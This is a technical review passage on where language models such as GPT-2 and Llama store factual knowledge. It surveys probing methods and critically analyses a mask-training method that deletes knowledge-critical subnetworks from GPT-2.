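There seems to be no equivalent study of GPT-2 that trains a probe on each block and tests it on a large set of stored facts. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work that found grammatical features throughout GPT-2's layers, but grammatical features are not factual knowledge. Most of what we know about reading GPT-2's layers comes from two lenses, which decode the model's next-word predictions, and from a method that decodes relations from the subject's vector.

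A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, with GPT-2 as the example. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream and $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix, it computes

$$\text{LogitLens}(x^{\ell}) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(x^{\ell})$$

It has no parameters of its own, so it can't learn any facts. The tuned lens's learned correction consists of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

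$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(x^{\ell}) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(A_\ell x^{\ell} + b_\ell)$$

A tuned lens for GPT-2 small uses about 590,000 extra parameters per layer, compared with 24 million for one of the heads in *BERTnesia*. It is trained to match the model's own final probability distribution rather than to predict the correct word, so if GPT-2 is going to complete a sentence wrongly, a good tuned lens will show the wrong word.

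Both lenses therefore measure how early the model's final prediction becomes readable, not where the model stores a fact. In the Space Needle prompt, a lens on the last token can't show "Seattle" until attention has brought the location there, even if an early MLP supplied the location. A lens on "Needle" is unlikely to show "Seattle" either, because the model is predicting the next word there, which is probably "is".

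Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, applied the logit lens to Llama 3, a newer decoder than GPT-2, using the prompt "The atomic number of Mg is". The correct answer, "12", entered the 50 most probable tokens only in much later layers than words such as "and". Yet linear probes trained to predict atomic numbers did well from the middle layers onwards. The middle layers contained the information, but not in a form that the output head could turn into the token "12".

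Linear relation decoding starts from the subject instead. Hernandez and colleagues developed it in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) and tested it on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-13B. Let $s$ be the vector at the last token of the subject in some middle layer, and $o$ the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. For a relation $r$, such as the country a city belongs to, the method looks for one matrix and one vector that work for every subject:

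$$o \approx W_r\, s + b_r$$

Hernandez and colleagues computed $W_r$ by averaging the derivative of $o$ with respect to $s$ over a few example subjects, rather than by training it on correct answers. The matrix therefore summarises how the rest of the network responds to small changes in the subject's vector. If it also predicts the model's answers for other subjects, the vector $s$ probably already distinguishes those subjects in the relevant respect, because a matrix computed from a handful of examples is unlikely to contain a list of the answers for all the others.

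The method worked well for some relations and badly for others. Where it worked, a fixed linear map could produce the model's answer from the subject's vector. Failure is harder to interpret, as with any decoder, because the later blocks might extract the attribute in a way that no single matrix can reproduce. Of the methods here that were applied to GPT-2, this is the closest to a direct probe of stored facts. It shows that GPT-2 XL's subject vectors contain usable information about certain attributes well before the output, but it doesn't give a general ranking of the 48 blocks.

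### The best layer depends on where one reads

More recent studies probe larger decoders layer by layer. Depending on the study, they place facts in the upper layers, in the middle, or about three quarters of the way up. The results differ partly because the studies probe different tokens and test different kinds of fact.

Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, studied facts that the prompt supplies. They chose 50 well-known facts and, for each, had ChatGPT write 100 passages supporting the true answer and 100 supporting a false one. They gave LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters one passage followed by a fixed question, such as "What is Mike Flanagan's occupation?" They then used a linear classifier to predict, from the vector of one token in the question, whether the passage supported the true or the false answer.

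Accuracy was a poor measure of success, because the classifier was often right at several layers that differed in how clearly they separated the passages. Ju and colleagues therefore measured usable information. Let $Y$ be the label, $R$ the vector and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of permitted classifiers, here linear ones. Usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$$

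$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\big]$$

Here $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that classifier $f$ gives to the correct label when it receives $R$, and $\varnothing$ is an empty input. Usable information is the number of bits by which the vector reduces the best classifier's uncertainty. With two equally common labels, the uncertainty without the vector is 1 bit. If the vector from layer 10 lets the classifier give the correct label a probability of 0.6 every time, the remaining uncertainty is 0.74 bits and the usable information is 0.26 bits. If layer 20 raises the probability to 0.9, the usable information rises to 0.85 bits, although accuracy is 100 per cent at both layers.

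Usable information at the last token of the question generally increased with depth, and Ju and colleagues conclude that the models encode more knowledge from the prompt in their upper layers. The 70-billion-parameter model was a partial exception because its score fell in the last few layers. The classifier succeeded in lower layers at words that name the subject or the relation, such as "Mike" and "occupation", and in later layers at other words. Near the top, it did better at the other words than at the subject and relation words.

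Ju and colleagues also made up four random passwords for "the president's laptop", so that the model could not rely on facts from training. With four possible passwords, complete information would be 2 bits. The table gives the usable information at the last token for selected layers of the 80-layer model, with and without unrelated passages between the password and the question.

| Layers | No unrelated passages | Five unrelated passages |
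|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 0.04 | −0.45 |
| 30–34 | 0.75 | −0.33 |
| 35–39 | 1.08 | −0.44 |
| 40–44 | 1.38 | 1.47 |
| 50–54 | 1.87 | 1.51 |
| 75–79 | 0.95 | 0.43 |

(Negative values mean the classifier did worse on new examples than it would have without the vector.) Without unrelated passages, usable information peaked about two thirds of the way up and fell to half that level in the last layers. When unrelated passages were added, the classifier could no longer read the password below layer 40, although the model still answered almost every question correctly. So text irrelevant to both the fact and the answer can change the layer at which a probe first succeeds.

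A model can answer these questions by copying from the prompt, so the study is about how LLaMA 2 passes on information from the prompt. Lei and Cooper offer a closer comparison because they tested facts learned in training. They wrote prompts about properties of the first 50 chemical elements, such as atomic number and group (the column of the periodic table), using 11 wordings for each prompt. They then used linear probes to predict the property from the last token's vector in several Llama models. The probes scored high at both the middle layers and the last layer.

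Then they changed the form of the prompt. The next token after "The group of Mg is" should be the answer, but the model will usually begin its reply to "What is the group of Mg?" with a word like "The". In the later layers, probes for the group did much worse on questions than on unfinished statements, especially in the smaller models. The model had learned the same property in the same training, but its upper layers contained less of it when the next word didn't require it.

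The probes could also recover an element's group from prompts about its atomic number. In the early and middle layers, they scored as well on these prompts as on prompts about the group itself, but in the later layers the scores fell considerably. This decline matches the drop on questions and suggests that the last token's vector holds a broad range of information about the element in the middle layers and a narrower range near the output. *BERTnesia* reports a high score in the last layer, which fits the same pattern because each test sentence requires the model to produce the fact immediately.

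### The best layer also depends on the fact

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, read the subject's position in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. They trained a separate probe for each relation and layer. It maps the subject's vector $s_\ell$ towards $D_t$, the row of the output matrix for the first token of the correct answer, and training minimises

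$$1 - \cos(W_r\, s_\ell + b_r,\; D_t)$$

They tested each probe on subjects that it had not met in training. For people, the average score was 0.44 at layer 0, before any block had run, and 0.69 at the best layer. (The score is the mean of one divided by the correct answer's rank, so 1 is perfect and an answer that always ranks second would give 0.5.)

A probe can read facts at layer 0, where the vector contains only what the embedding table associates with the tokens of a name. A first name is good evidence of gender, and a surname can suggest a country or a language. Wallat and colleagues mention earlier findings that BERT tends to give people with French-sounding or German-sounding names the matching nationality. A probe can also do fairly well by learning which answers are common. Some of the probe's success at layer 0 therefore likely comes from informed guessing, and it doesn't show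 that the embedding table stores facts about each person.

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment on T-REx with three of the models. They kept only facts that counted as known, meaning that the answer's first token was among the model's top three predictions. At the best layer, the probes ranked the correct token first in 53 to 55 per cent of cases, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for a baseline that always gave the most common answer. The scores rose from layer 0, peaked about 75 per cent of the way through the layers and dipped slightly at the end.

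That peak is an average over relations. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 blocks, the probe for "genre" worked best after 8 blocks, the one for "languages spoken" after 16 and the one for "place of birth" after 24. The best layer on the main dataset also differed considerably between models, as this table shows (in percent of depth).

| Kind of subject | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 |
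|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 88 | 90 | 30 |
| Companies | 100 | 75 | 90 | 100 |
| Buildings | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Films | 100 | 88 | 90 | 40 |
| Programming languages | 100 | 25 | 30 | 30 |

Ravfogel and colleagues describe the best layer as roughly 50 to 80 per cent of the way through the network. In their full results, which include a fifth model, the best layer falls in that range for only 4 of the 25 combinations of model and subject. They may have based the range on a different readout, because the text gives the last token of the subject as the default, while the detailed results average over all its tokens. The scores also level off in the upper half, so a small difference in score can move the peak a long way. The table shows that one "best layer for facts" would be a poor description even of a single model, but it is not good evidence that Phi-4 keeps its knowledge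 of people at 30 per cent of its depth.

In a small experiment in the same paper, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-block GPT-style model on about 184,000 factual sentences, which it memorised almost completely. Their probes read the correct attribute from the subject's vector in 71 per cent of cases before the block and in 52 per cent after it. They propose that training pushes the block's output at the subject towards the next word of the sentence, which isn't the answer. A similar effect could make facts harder for probes to read at the subject's position in GPT-2's upper blocks, even if GPT-2 still used those facts at the last token.

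### Did the probe learn the answer itself?

A probe is a model with its own parameters, and it can succeed by learning the task instead of reading the answer. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives every word a random label, which stays the same each time the word occurs. Nothing in the language model can represent these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference in accuracy the probe's selectivity:

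$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

In an invented example, a large probe gets 97 per cent on the real task and 92 per cent on the control, while a small one gets 95 and 60. The large probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 35 for the small one. Its 97 per cent is weak evidence about the language model, because the probe does nearly as well with arbitrary labels.

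The periodic table is a good case for such a control. The data cover only 50 elements, and the vectors have thousands of dimensions. If magnesium appears in both the training and test sets, in different wordings, a probe can memorise the number 12 in training and output it whenever a vector identifies magnesium. One could reassign the atomic numbers at random, so that magnesium always had tin's number, and retrain the probe. If it did equally well, the original score would show only that the vector identifies the element.

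Measuring usable information doesn't remove this problem. Usable information measures how easily a given class of classifiers can predict the label, and a classifier that recognises subjects and memorises their labels also extracts it. Ravfogel and colleagues tested on new subjects, which prevents simple memorisation. A classifier can still use cues in names or guess common answers, so they needed a baseline.

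McGovern and colleagues probed Llama 3 for parallel phrases in Latin sermons. Their best probe of the one-billion-parameter model scored 0.93 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1, but ranking the phrases only by their distance from each other in the text scored 0.98. Phrases that mirror each other usually stand close together, so a probe could use distance as a shortcut and score high without any understanding of style.

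In the same experiment, McGovern and colleagues also asked Llama models to rank the phrases in a prompt, and the models scored only 0.17 to 0.18. The prompts listed the phrases in random order to remove clues from their position, and those clues may have accounted for much of the probe's success. The low scores therefore don't prove that the models had the information and failed to express it.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

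Even a selective probe tested on new subjects shows only that the information is present. In the invented cafe example, a decoder could read "restaurant" from a vector after block 11 even if no later head used it. To find out whether a model uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) proposed removing it and observing how the model's behaviour changes, a method they call *Amnesic Probing*.

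They start with a linear classifier that predicts the property from a vector $h$. If the classifier relies on a single direction $w$, they subtract the part of $h$ that lies in that direction:

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{w^\top w}\, w$$

The classifier now gets the same value for every word. Another linear classifier may still succeed with a different direction, so they train a new one on $h'$, remove its direction too, and repeat until linear classifiers do no better than chance. Then they run the rest of the model on the altered vectors. Removing many directions could damage the model for unrelated reasons, so they also remove the same number of random directions for comparison.

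Suppose a probe can read a city's country from block 8 with 90 per cent accuracy. If removing the country information leaves the model's answers about countries unchanged, those answers didn't depend on what the probe was reading there. If the answers fail, and removing random directions does little harm, they did depend on it. Elazar and colleagues applied this method to BERT, using properties such as parts of speech, and found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model's word predictions depended on the property. They didn't test stored facts, and a linear method can leave information behind in a form that later blocks can still use. But their result is a reason not to assume that the layer with the best factual probe matters most to the output.

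Lei and Cooper partly carried out such a test for facts. They calculated a vector for each element from its place in the periodic table and the vectors of the other elements. They then gave Llama-3.1-70B a prompt about the atomic number of an unspecified "element", and replaced the activation at the last token with this vector after 20 of the model's 80 layers. When they arranged the elements on a spiral that followed the columns of the table, the model's answer was within 2 of the correct number for about 70 per cent of the elements. This fell to 38 per cent when they arranged the elements in a line in the correct order, and to 10 per cent when they shuffled the atomic numbers on the line. The later layers could therefore use this information when it was inserted a quarter of the way through the model. When they made the same replacement after layer 30, the model mostly produced something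 other than a number. Lei and Cooper suggest that by then the activations at other positions may already have determined the output.

Ravfogel and colleagues could go further with small models because they controlled every fact. They trained one-block transformers on 4,096 subjects with up to 16 random attributes each. When the subject embeddings were free to change in training, a linear map for each relation could read the right attribute from the embedding. Changing one attribute in an embedding changed the model's answer for that relation and left its other answers mostly intact. They then replaced all the facts with new ones, calculated embeddings to match, and kept the old MLP. Without further training, the MLP gave the correct answer in a substantial share of cases.

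In these models, the facts were in the embedding table, and the MLP had learned to pick out whichever attribute the prompt asked for. This differs from the key-value memories of Geva and colleagues, in which the MLP's weights hold the associations. A probe on the output would have succeeded in either case. For the pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues have only the probe scores, which they acknowledge are correlations. Going beyond correlation in GPT-2 requires experiments that change its weights or activations.

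## How is a mask trained to delete chosen facts from GPT-2?

Bayazit and colleagues freeze GPT-2's weights and attach a trainable score to each weight they are willing to delete. They then adjust the scores until setting the highest-scoring weights to zero lowers the probability GPT-2 gives to a chosen group of facts, while leaving its predictions for other facts and ordinary text mostly unchanged. They call the deleted weights a knowledge-critical subnetwork. They search for it only in the upper half of the blocks (6 to 11 in GPT-2 small), citing the 2019 probing studies and a small comparison of masked depths. Their main results can therefore show that weights in the upper half matter for a fact, but not that the lower half matters less.

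Researchers had already trained masks for other purposes. Zhao and colleagues used them in 2020 as an alternative to fine-tuning. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber used them to look for separate modules inside a network. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021), Cao, Sanh and Rush used a mask as a probe, to find a subnetwork of a pretrained model that could do a linguistic task. On a model with random weights, the mask did much worse than an ordinary probe at two of the tasks, which suggests that it is less able to learn a task by itself. The subnetworks for parts of speech, grammatical links and names followed the same order of depth that Tenney and colleagues had reported for BERT. Bayazit and colleagues look for weights that GPT-2 needs to recall the chosen facts, rather than weights that can perform a task.

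### From a score to a deleted weight

Let $\theta$ be the list of GPT-2's weights, and let $m$ be a list of the same length, with a 1 for every weight in the subnetwork and a 0 for every other weight. After the deletion, the model runs on $\tilde m \odot \theta$, where $\tilde m = 1 - m$ and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The mask never deletes the embeddings, output head, normalisation parameters or biases. This leaves about 42 million weights in GPT-2 small that it can delete.

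Gradient descent changes numbers in small steps, so it can't directly train a value that has to be 0 or 1. Bayazit and colleagues instead train a real number $l_i$ for each weight and convert it into a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l_i - \log(\log U_1 / \log U_2)}{\tau}\right) \tag{1}$$

$\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, and $U_1$ and $U_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the scores come to 0 or 1. The scores follow the concrete distribution, a smooth substitute for tossing a weighted coin. A score is above 0.5 whenever $l_i$ is greater than the noise term, which happens with probability $\sigma(l_i)$. A weight with $l_i = 2$ has a score above 0.5 in 88 per cent of draws, and one with $l_i = -2$ in 12 per cent.

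The next step turns the score into a decision:

$$m_i = \left[\mathbb{1}_{s_i > 0.5} - s_i\right]_{\text{detach}} + s_i \tag{2}$$

$\mathbb{1}_{s_i > 0.5}$ equals 1 if the score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.7 gives (1 − 0.7) + 0.7 = 1, and a score of 0.3 gives (0 − 0.3) + 0.3 = 0, so each weight is either fully present or fully absent. "Detach" means the software treats the bracket as a constant when it calculates gradients. Only the last $s_i$ contributes to the gradient, so the derivative of $m_i$ with respect to $s_i$ is 1. Without this method, known as a straight-through estimator, the derivative would be zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to a score of 0.7, for example, doesn't change whether the weight is kept.

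Cao and colleagues used a softer version, which *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes. It stretches the scores to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets any below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. Some weights can then be partly present during training, and the scores are rounded to 0 or 1 afterwards.

We can work out what the gradient tells the search. The remaining model uses the weight $w_i = (1 - m_i)\,\theta_i$, so for any loss $\mathcal{L}$

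$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m_i} = -\theta_i\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i}$$

For a weight that is still present, this is a linear estimate of how the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. Training raises the scores of weights whose removal should lower the loss. But each estimate assumes that all other weights stay as they are at that step, so the search may not find the same subnetwork twice, and different random seeds do give mostly different weights.

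At the start of training, every weight has $\sigma(l_i) = 0.45$. With the noise in equation 1, the first draw would select about 45 per cent of the weights. Bayazit and colleagues expect this starting value to give an empty subnetwork, which it would if they compared 0.45 with the threshold directly.

### Four losses

The suppression loss applies to the target facts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(U_V \,\|\, f(x, \tilde m \odot \theta)\big) \tag{3}$$

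Here $x$ is a prompt such as "A cafe is a", $f(x, \tilde m \odot \theta)$ is the remaining model's probability distribution over the next token, and $U_V$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(P \| Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$, measures how far $Q$ is from $P$ and is zero if the two are identical.

This loss doesn't include the correct tail. In the invented five-word example, deleting a few weights cut the probability of "restaurant" from 0.342 to 0.041 but raised the suppression loss from 0.98 to 1.11, because "place" absorbed most of the lost probability and the distribution became less even. The loss therefore trains GPT-2 to be uncertain in general about what follows "A cafe is a", which makes "restaurant" less probable.

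On its own, this loss could be satisfied by wrecking the model. The maintenance loss counteracts that:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{maintain}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x, \theta) \,\|\, f(x, \tilde m \odot \theta)\big) \tag{4}$$

The loss term for preserving the model's other behavior compares the predictions of the model after deletion with those of the original model, $f(x,\theta)$. It is lowest when the deletion leaves the predictions unchanged, whether or not the original predictions were correct. Bayazit and colleagues apply this term twice, once to control facts and once to ordinary text.

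The last loss keeps the subnetwork small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}} = \frac{1}{|\theta|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\theta|} \sigma(l_i) \tag{5}$$

where $|\theta|$ is the number of weights under consideration. Since $\sigma(l_i)$ is the probability of selecting weight $i$, the sum divided by $|\theta|$ is the share of weights that an average draw would delete. The total is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}} \tag{6}$$

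where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}$ is the maintenance loss on the control facts and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the maintenance loss on ordinary text. The $\lambda$s set the importance of each loss. Bayazit and colleagues use 1.5 for suppression and 1 for each maintenance loss. The weight on sparsity starts at 2 and rises to 3 in the second half of training, which takes 40,000 steps for GPT-2 small.

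### Which facts to delete and which to keep

Bayazit and colleagues built seven target sets from WordNet, with 11 to 19 triplets each, and three from ConceptNet, with 36 to 40. For each set they picked a starting concept, such as "location" or "fruit", and collected triplets within three steps of it in the database. The WordNet sets contain only IsA facts, such as "A district is a region". The ConceptNet sets mix 12 to 15 relations.

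The control facts come from the same databases. WordNet supplies 9,751 triplets for training and 50 for evaluation, and ConceptNet supplies 5,455 for training and 606 for evaluation. The ordinary text is WikiText-2, in passages of 512 tokens. To keep the targets out of the controls, Bayazit and colleagues removed every triplet that shared an entity with any target set, so the controls can't be used to detect damage to closely related facts. If the search deletes "A district is a region", for example, no control fact tests what else GPT-2 still associates with districts or regions.

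Deleting more than 1 per cent of the weights could do some harm wherever they are, so Bayazit and colleagues compare the learned mask with a random mask that deletes the same share of weights in each module. If the learned mask deletes 3 per cent of the weights in the MLP of block 8, the random mask also deletes 3 per cent there. Any difference in the results must then come from which weights the learned mask selects within each module.

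The scores change throughout training, so they also had to choose which checkpoint of the mask to report. They first looked for one that raised perplexity by at least 35 on the targets, at most 5 on the control facts and at most 1 on text. If there was none, they raised the two upper limits in stages, up to 15 and 4, and if that failed they took the last checkpoint. They list only one held-out set of control facts per database, so they probably used it both to choose the checkpoint and to report the side effects. If so, the side effects will look somewhat smaller than they are.

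### What the deletion does to GPT-2 small

The table gives the average change in perplexity over three random seeds. Rows in italics show the undamaged model. "Weights kept" is the sparsity. For neuron masks, which delete weights in larger groups, it is the share of neurons.

| Data and mask | Weights kept | Target facts | Control facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WordNet, undamaged* | *100%* | *162.4* | *73.2* | *37.7* |
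| Learned weight mask | 98.6% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights | 98.6% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Learned neuron mask | 95.3% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | 95.3% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |
| *ConceptNet, undamaged* | *100%* | *429.0* | *172.3* | *37.7* |
| Learned weight mask | 99.1% | +636.4 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| Random weights | 99.1% | +21.0 | +14.6 | +1.5 |
| Learned neuron mask | 94.9% | +22,422 | +71.9 | +5.4 |
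| Random neurons | 94.9% | +110.7 | +70.4 | +11.2 |

On WordNet, the learned weight mask deletes about 600,000 weights. It raises perplexity on the targets 24 times as much as random deletion does, and it harms the control facts and control text less. This is strong evidence that the mask selects weights specifically connected to the target prompts.

The control result of −0.2 is an average over runs that range from −7.0 to +4.0, so gains and losses partly cancel. The correct word's average rank on the control facts gets slightly worse, by 1.4 places from 9.7. These changes are still small, but the average doesn't show that every control fact stayed the same.

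Neuron masks work less well. In this study, a neuron is one input of a weight matrix, and masking it deletes all the weights attached to that input. Such a neuron corresponds to one of Geva and colleagues' key-value pairs only in the second matrix of an MLP. Neuron masks suppress the targets more strongly, but they also harm the control facts considerably, more than random deletion does on WordNet and about as much on ConceptNet. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that a neuron often contributes to several unrelated things (superposition), so removing it to delete one fact damages others. Masking single weights allows finer selection. These results don't fit easily with the idea that a handful of neurons store each fact, at least for category facts in the upper half of GPT-2.

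### What each loss contributes

Bayazit and colleagues retrained the weight mask without one loss at a time, using three target sets and two seeds.

| Losses used | Weights kept | Target facts | Control facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 98.6% | +378.1 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| No suppression | 99.5% | −7.2 | −3.2 | +0.2 |
| No text loss | 99.2% | +259.8 | +9.0 | +25.9 |
| No control-fact loss | 99.8% | +21,141 | +1,697.5 | +0.2 |

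The last row is the most informative. If nothing protects the control facts, the search deletes only 0.2 per cent of the weights, or about 85,000, and GPT-2 becomes very bad at completing sentences like "A casserole is a", while its performance on Wikipedia text hardly changes. The easiest way to suppress a few category facts is therefore to disable something that all such sentences depend on. The control loss rules out this solution, but only as far as the control facts can detect it. (Bayazit and colleagues didn't test the method without the sparsity loss, because the search then stays at its initial sparsity.)

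They also tried training a mask to find weights that predict the correct tails without the rest of the masked region. Deleting this subnetwork raised perplexity by 154.0 on the target facts, but also by 83.5 on the control facts. The weights that are enough to express a fact can therefore include weights that many other facts also depend on.

The strength of the suppression depends heavily on the loss weights. In a small test with two target sets and one seed, setting one $\lambda$ to 3 and the others to 1 raised target perplexity by 17 when the larger weight was on ordinary text, by 81 when it was on control facts and by 12,516 when it was on suppression. In the last case, the average change on the control facts was still zero. The increase of 590.9 therefore results from one particular compromise between the losses, and we can't treat it as a measure of how much of the knowledge is in the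 upper half.

### How large is the effect?

The same proportional drop in a correct word's probability raises perplexity more when that probability is already low, so an increase of 590.9 may be less drastic than it sounds. For example, if a deletion divides the probability by three, a word that GPT-2 gave 50 per cent rises in perplexity by 4, from 2 to 6. A word that it gave 0.5 per cent rises by 400, from 200 to 600.

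Bayazit and colleagues also report the change in log-probability, which avoids this problem. On WordNet it averages −1.1. They don't give the base of the logarithm, but we can infer from their results that they used natural logarithms. In the most successful run on the "change" set, perplexity rose from 109.7 to 1,515.3, or 13.8 times. The natural logarithm of 13.8 is 2.6, which matches the largest fall in their table, while the base-10 logarithm is 1.1. An average change of −1.1 therefore means that the correct word's probability fell to about a third of its original value. For random deletion the change is −0.1, which means the probability fell by about 10 per cent.

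The average also hides large differences between the seven sets:

| Target set | Perplexity before | Average increase | Range over three seeds | Change in log-probability | Probability divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| building | 51.9 | 62.3 | 13.2 to 114.1 | −0.7 | 2.0 |
| communication | 96.3 | 104.8 | 61.1 to 165.9 | −0.7 | 2.0 |
| change | 109.7 | 567.2 | 38.7 to 1,405.6 | −1.4 | 4.1 |
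| statement | 170.2 | 152.5 | 53.5 to 248.7 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| location | 198.0 | 810.5 | 469.2 to 1,200.7 | −1.6 | 5.0 |
| representation | 210.7 | 221.8 | 115.5 to 334.4 | −0.7 | 2.0 |
| magnitude | 299.9 | 2,216.9 | 1,730.7 to 2,665.1 | −2.1 | 8.2 |

More than half of the average increase comes from "magnitude", which has 12 triplets and the highest initial perplexity. In four of the seven sets, the correct word kept about half of its probability. The weakest run on "building" raised perplexity by only 13.2, below the minimum that Bayazit and colleagues set for choosing a checkpoint, so the search in that run must have failed by their standard.

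The correct word's average rank also fell, from about 45th before the deletion to about 366th afterwards, again largely because of "magnitude". But 366th place is still in the top 1 per cent of the vocabulary. The correct word also keeps a probability of roughly 0.2 per cent, which is about 100 times what it would have under the uniform distribution that the suppression loss is meant to produce.

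### Other wordings

Bayazit and colleagues tested the damaged model on 20 wordings they had not used in training. Perplexity on the targets rose by 492 for "communication", 685 for "location" and 916 for "representation", while control perplexity barely rose or fell. They conclude that the suppression carries over to paraphrases.

Average perplexity on the paraphrases rose by about 700 from 3,231 in the undamaged model, which corresponds to a fall in probability of roughly 18 per cent. On the training wordings, perplexity for the same three sets more than tripled. The comparison is rough because a few very improbable answers can dominate an average perplexity. The paraphrase test therefore gives only limited support to the view that the mask removes a fact in general and not just GPT-2's response to one sentence.

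### Larger models

For the three larger versions of GPT-2, Bayazit and colleagues used the same three target sets with two seeds. The perplexities before deletion are averages over the sets, and the row for GPT-2 small covers the same sets for comparison.

| Model | Weights kept | Targets before | Targets, learned mask | Targets, random | Controls, learned mask | Controls, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
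| small | 98.8% | 168 | +379 | +24 | +0.7 | +17.0 |
| medium | 96.4% | 97 | +256 | +32 | +2.5 | +9.2 |
| large | 98.2% | 101 | +5,780 | +7 | +3.2 | +2.9 |
| XL | 99.3% | 75 | +536 | +2 | +3.2 | +0.1 |

The learned mask suppresses the targets far more than random deletion in every model, so the method isn't limited to GPT-2 small. But the effect doesn't change steadily with model size. The figure for GPT-2 large depends mostly on "representation", where one seed gave an increase of 3,042 and the other 23,685. In GPT-2 medium, one run on "communication" lowered the target perplexity slightly.

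In GPT-2 small and medium, the learned mask harms the control facts less than random deletion does, but in GPT-2 XL it harms them more. The mask raises XL's perplexity on these facts by 3.2. Bayazit and colleagues call this change negligible, but it is an increase of about 10 per cent over the undamaged model's 30.8.

GPT-2 gave the correct word a low probability for many of the facts in these experiments. Even in "building", the easiest set for the small model, that probability was typically about 2 per cent, and XL did no better on its three sets. The experiments therefore mostly show that deleting selected weights in the upper half can reduce a probability that was already low. A fact that GPT-2 completes with high probability, such as the location of the Space Needle, might depend on more weights outside the upper half and be harder to suppress from the upper half alone. It might also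 be easier to isolate, if it depends less on general knowledge of how people use common nouns. Target sets made up of facts that the undamaged model ranks first would help to settle this, because the deletion would then have to change a right answer into a wrong one.

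## What changes when the mask may reach the lower layers?

Bayazit and colleagues decided to mask only the upper half of GPT-2 after a small experiment on GPT-2 small. They trained masks over the top 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of its 12 blocks. Masks over the top quarter suppressed the target facts most, and masks over all 12 blocks least.

Every mask that reached further down also covered more weights, so the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from the effect of mask size. The widest search also probably did badly because it was harder to train, so these results don't establish that the facts are near the top.

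### Four depths

Each row of the table averages eight runs (four target sets with two random seeds each). The middle columns give the change in perplexity, and the brackets give the lowest and highest run.

| Blocks masked | Weights kept | Target facts | Control facts | Ordinary text | Acceptable checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 (100%) | 95.6% (94.9 to 96.6) | +242.7 (−26.6 to 1,254.3) | +11.8 (6.7 to 15.9) | +1.3 (1.0 to 1.7) | 1.1 |
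| 3–11 (75%) | 97.3% (94.4 to 98.3) | +669.7 (−8.7 to 2,119.7) | −1.4 (−8.3 to 10.8) | +1.0 (0.5 to 2.9) | 76.9 |
| 6–11 (50%) | 98.6% (97.1 to 99.2) | +870.4 (38.7 to 2,665.1) | +0.4 (−2.6 to 4.0) | +0.5 (0.3 to 1.0) | 104.1 |
| 9–11 (25%) | 99.2% (98.0 to 99.7) | +1,185.0 (62.3 to 4,787.0) | +4.2 (0.1 to 9.5) | +0.4 (0.0 to 0.8) | 103.2 |

The last column is the average number of checkpoints per run that met the limits on suppression and side effects. With the whole stack masked, about nine checkpoints met them across all eight runs.

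The mask never covers the embedding tables, so even "100 per cent" coverage includes only about 85 million of GPT-2 small's 124 million parameters, or 68 per cent. If the model stores part of a fact in its embeddings, none of these masks can delete that part.

The mask suppressed facts best when it was limited to the top quarter of the layers, but Bayazit and colleagues considered the scores for the top half similar and chose the top half because it gives the search more weights to choose from. They also cite *BERTnesia* for the point that knowledge isn't only in the last few layers. Nothing in the experiment suggests that facts begin at block 6.

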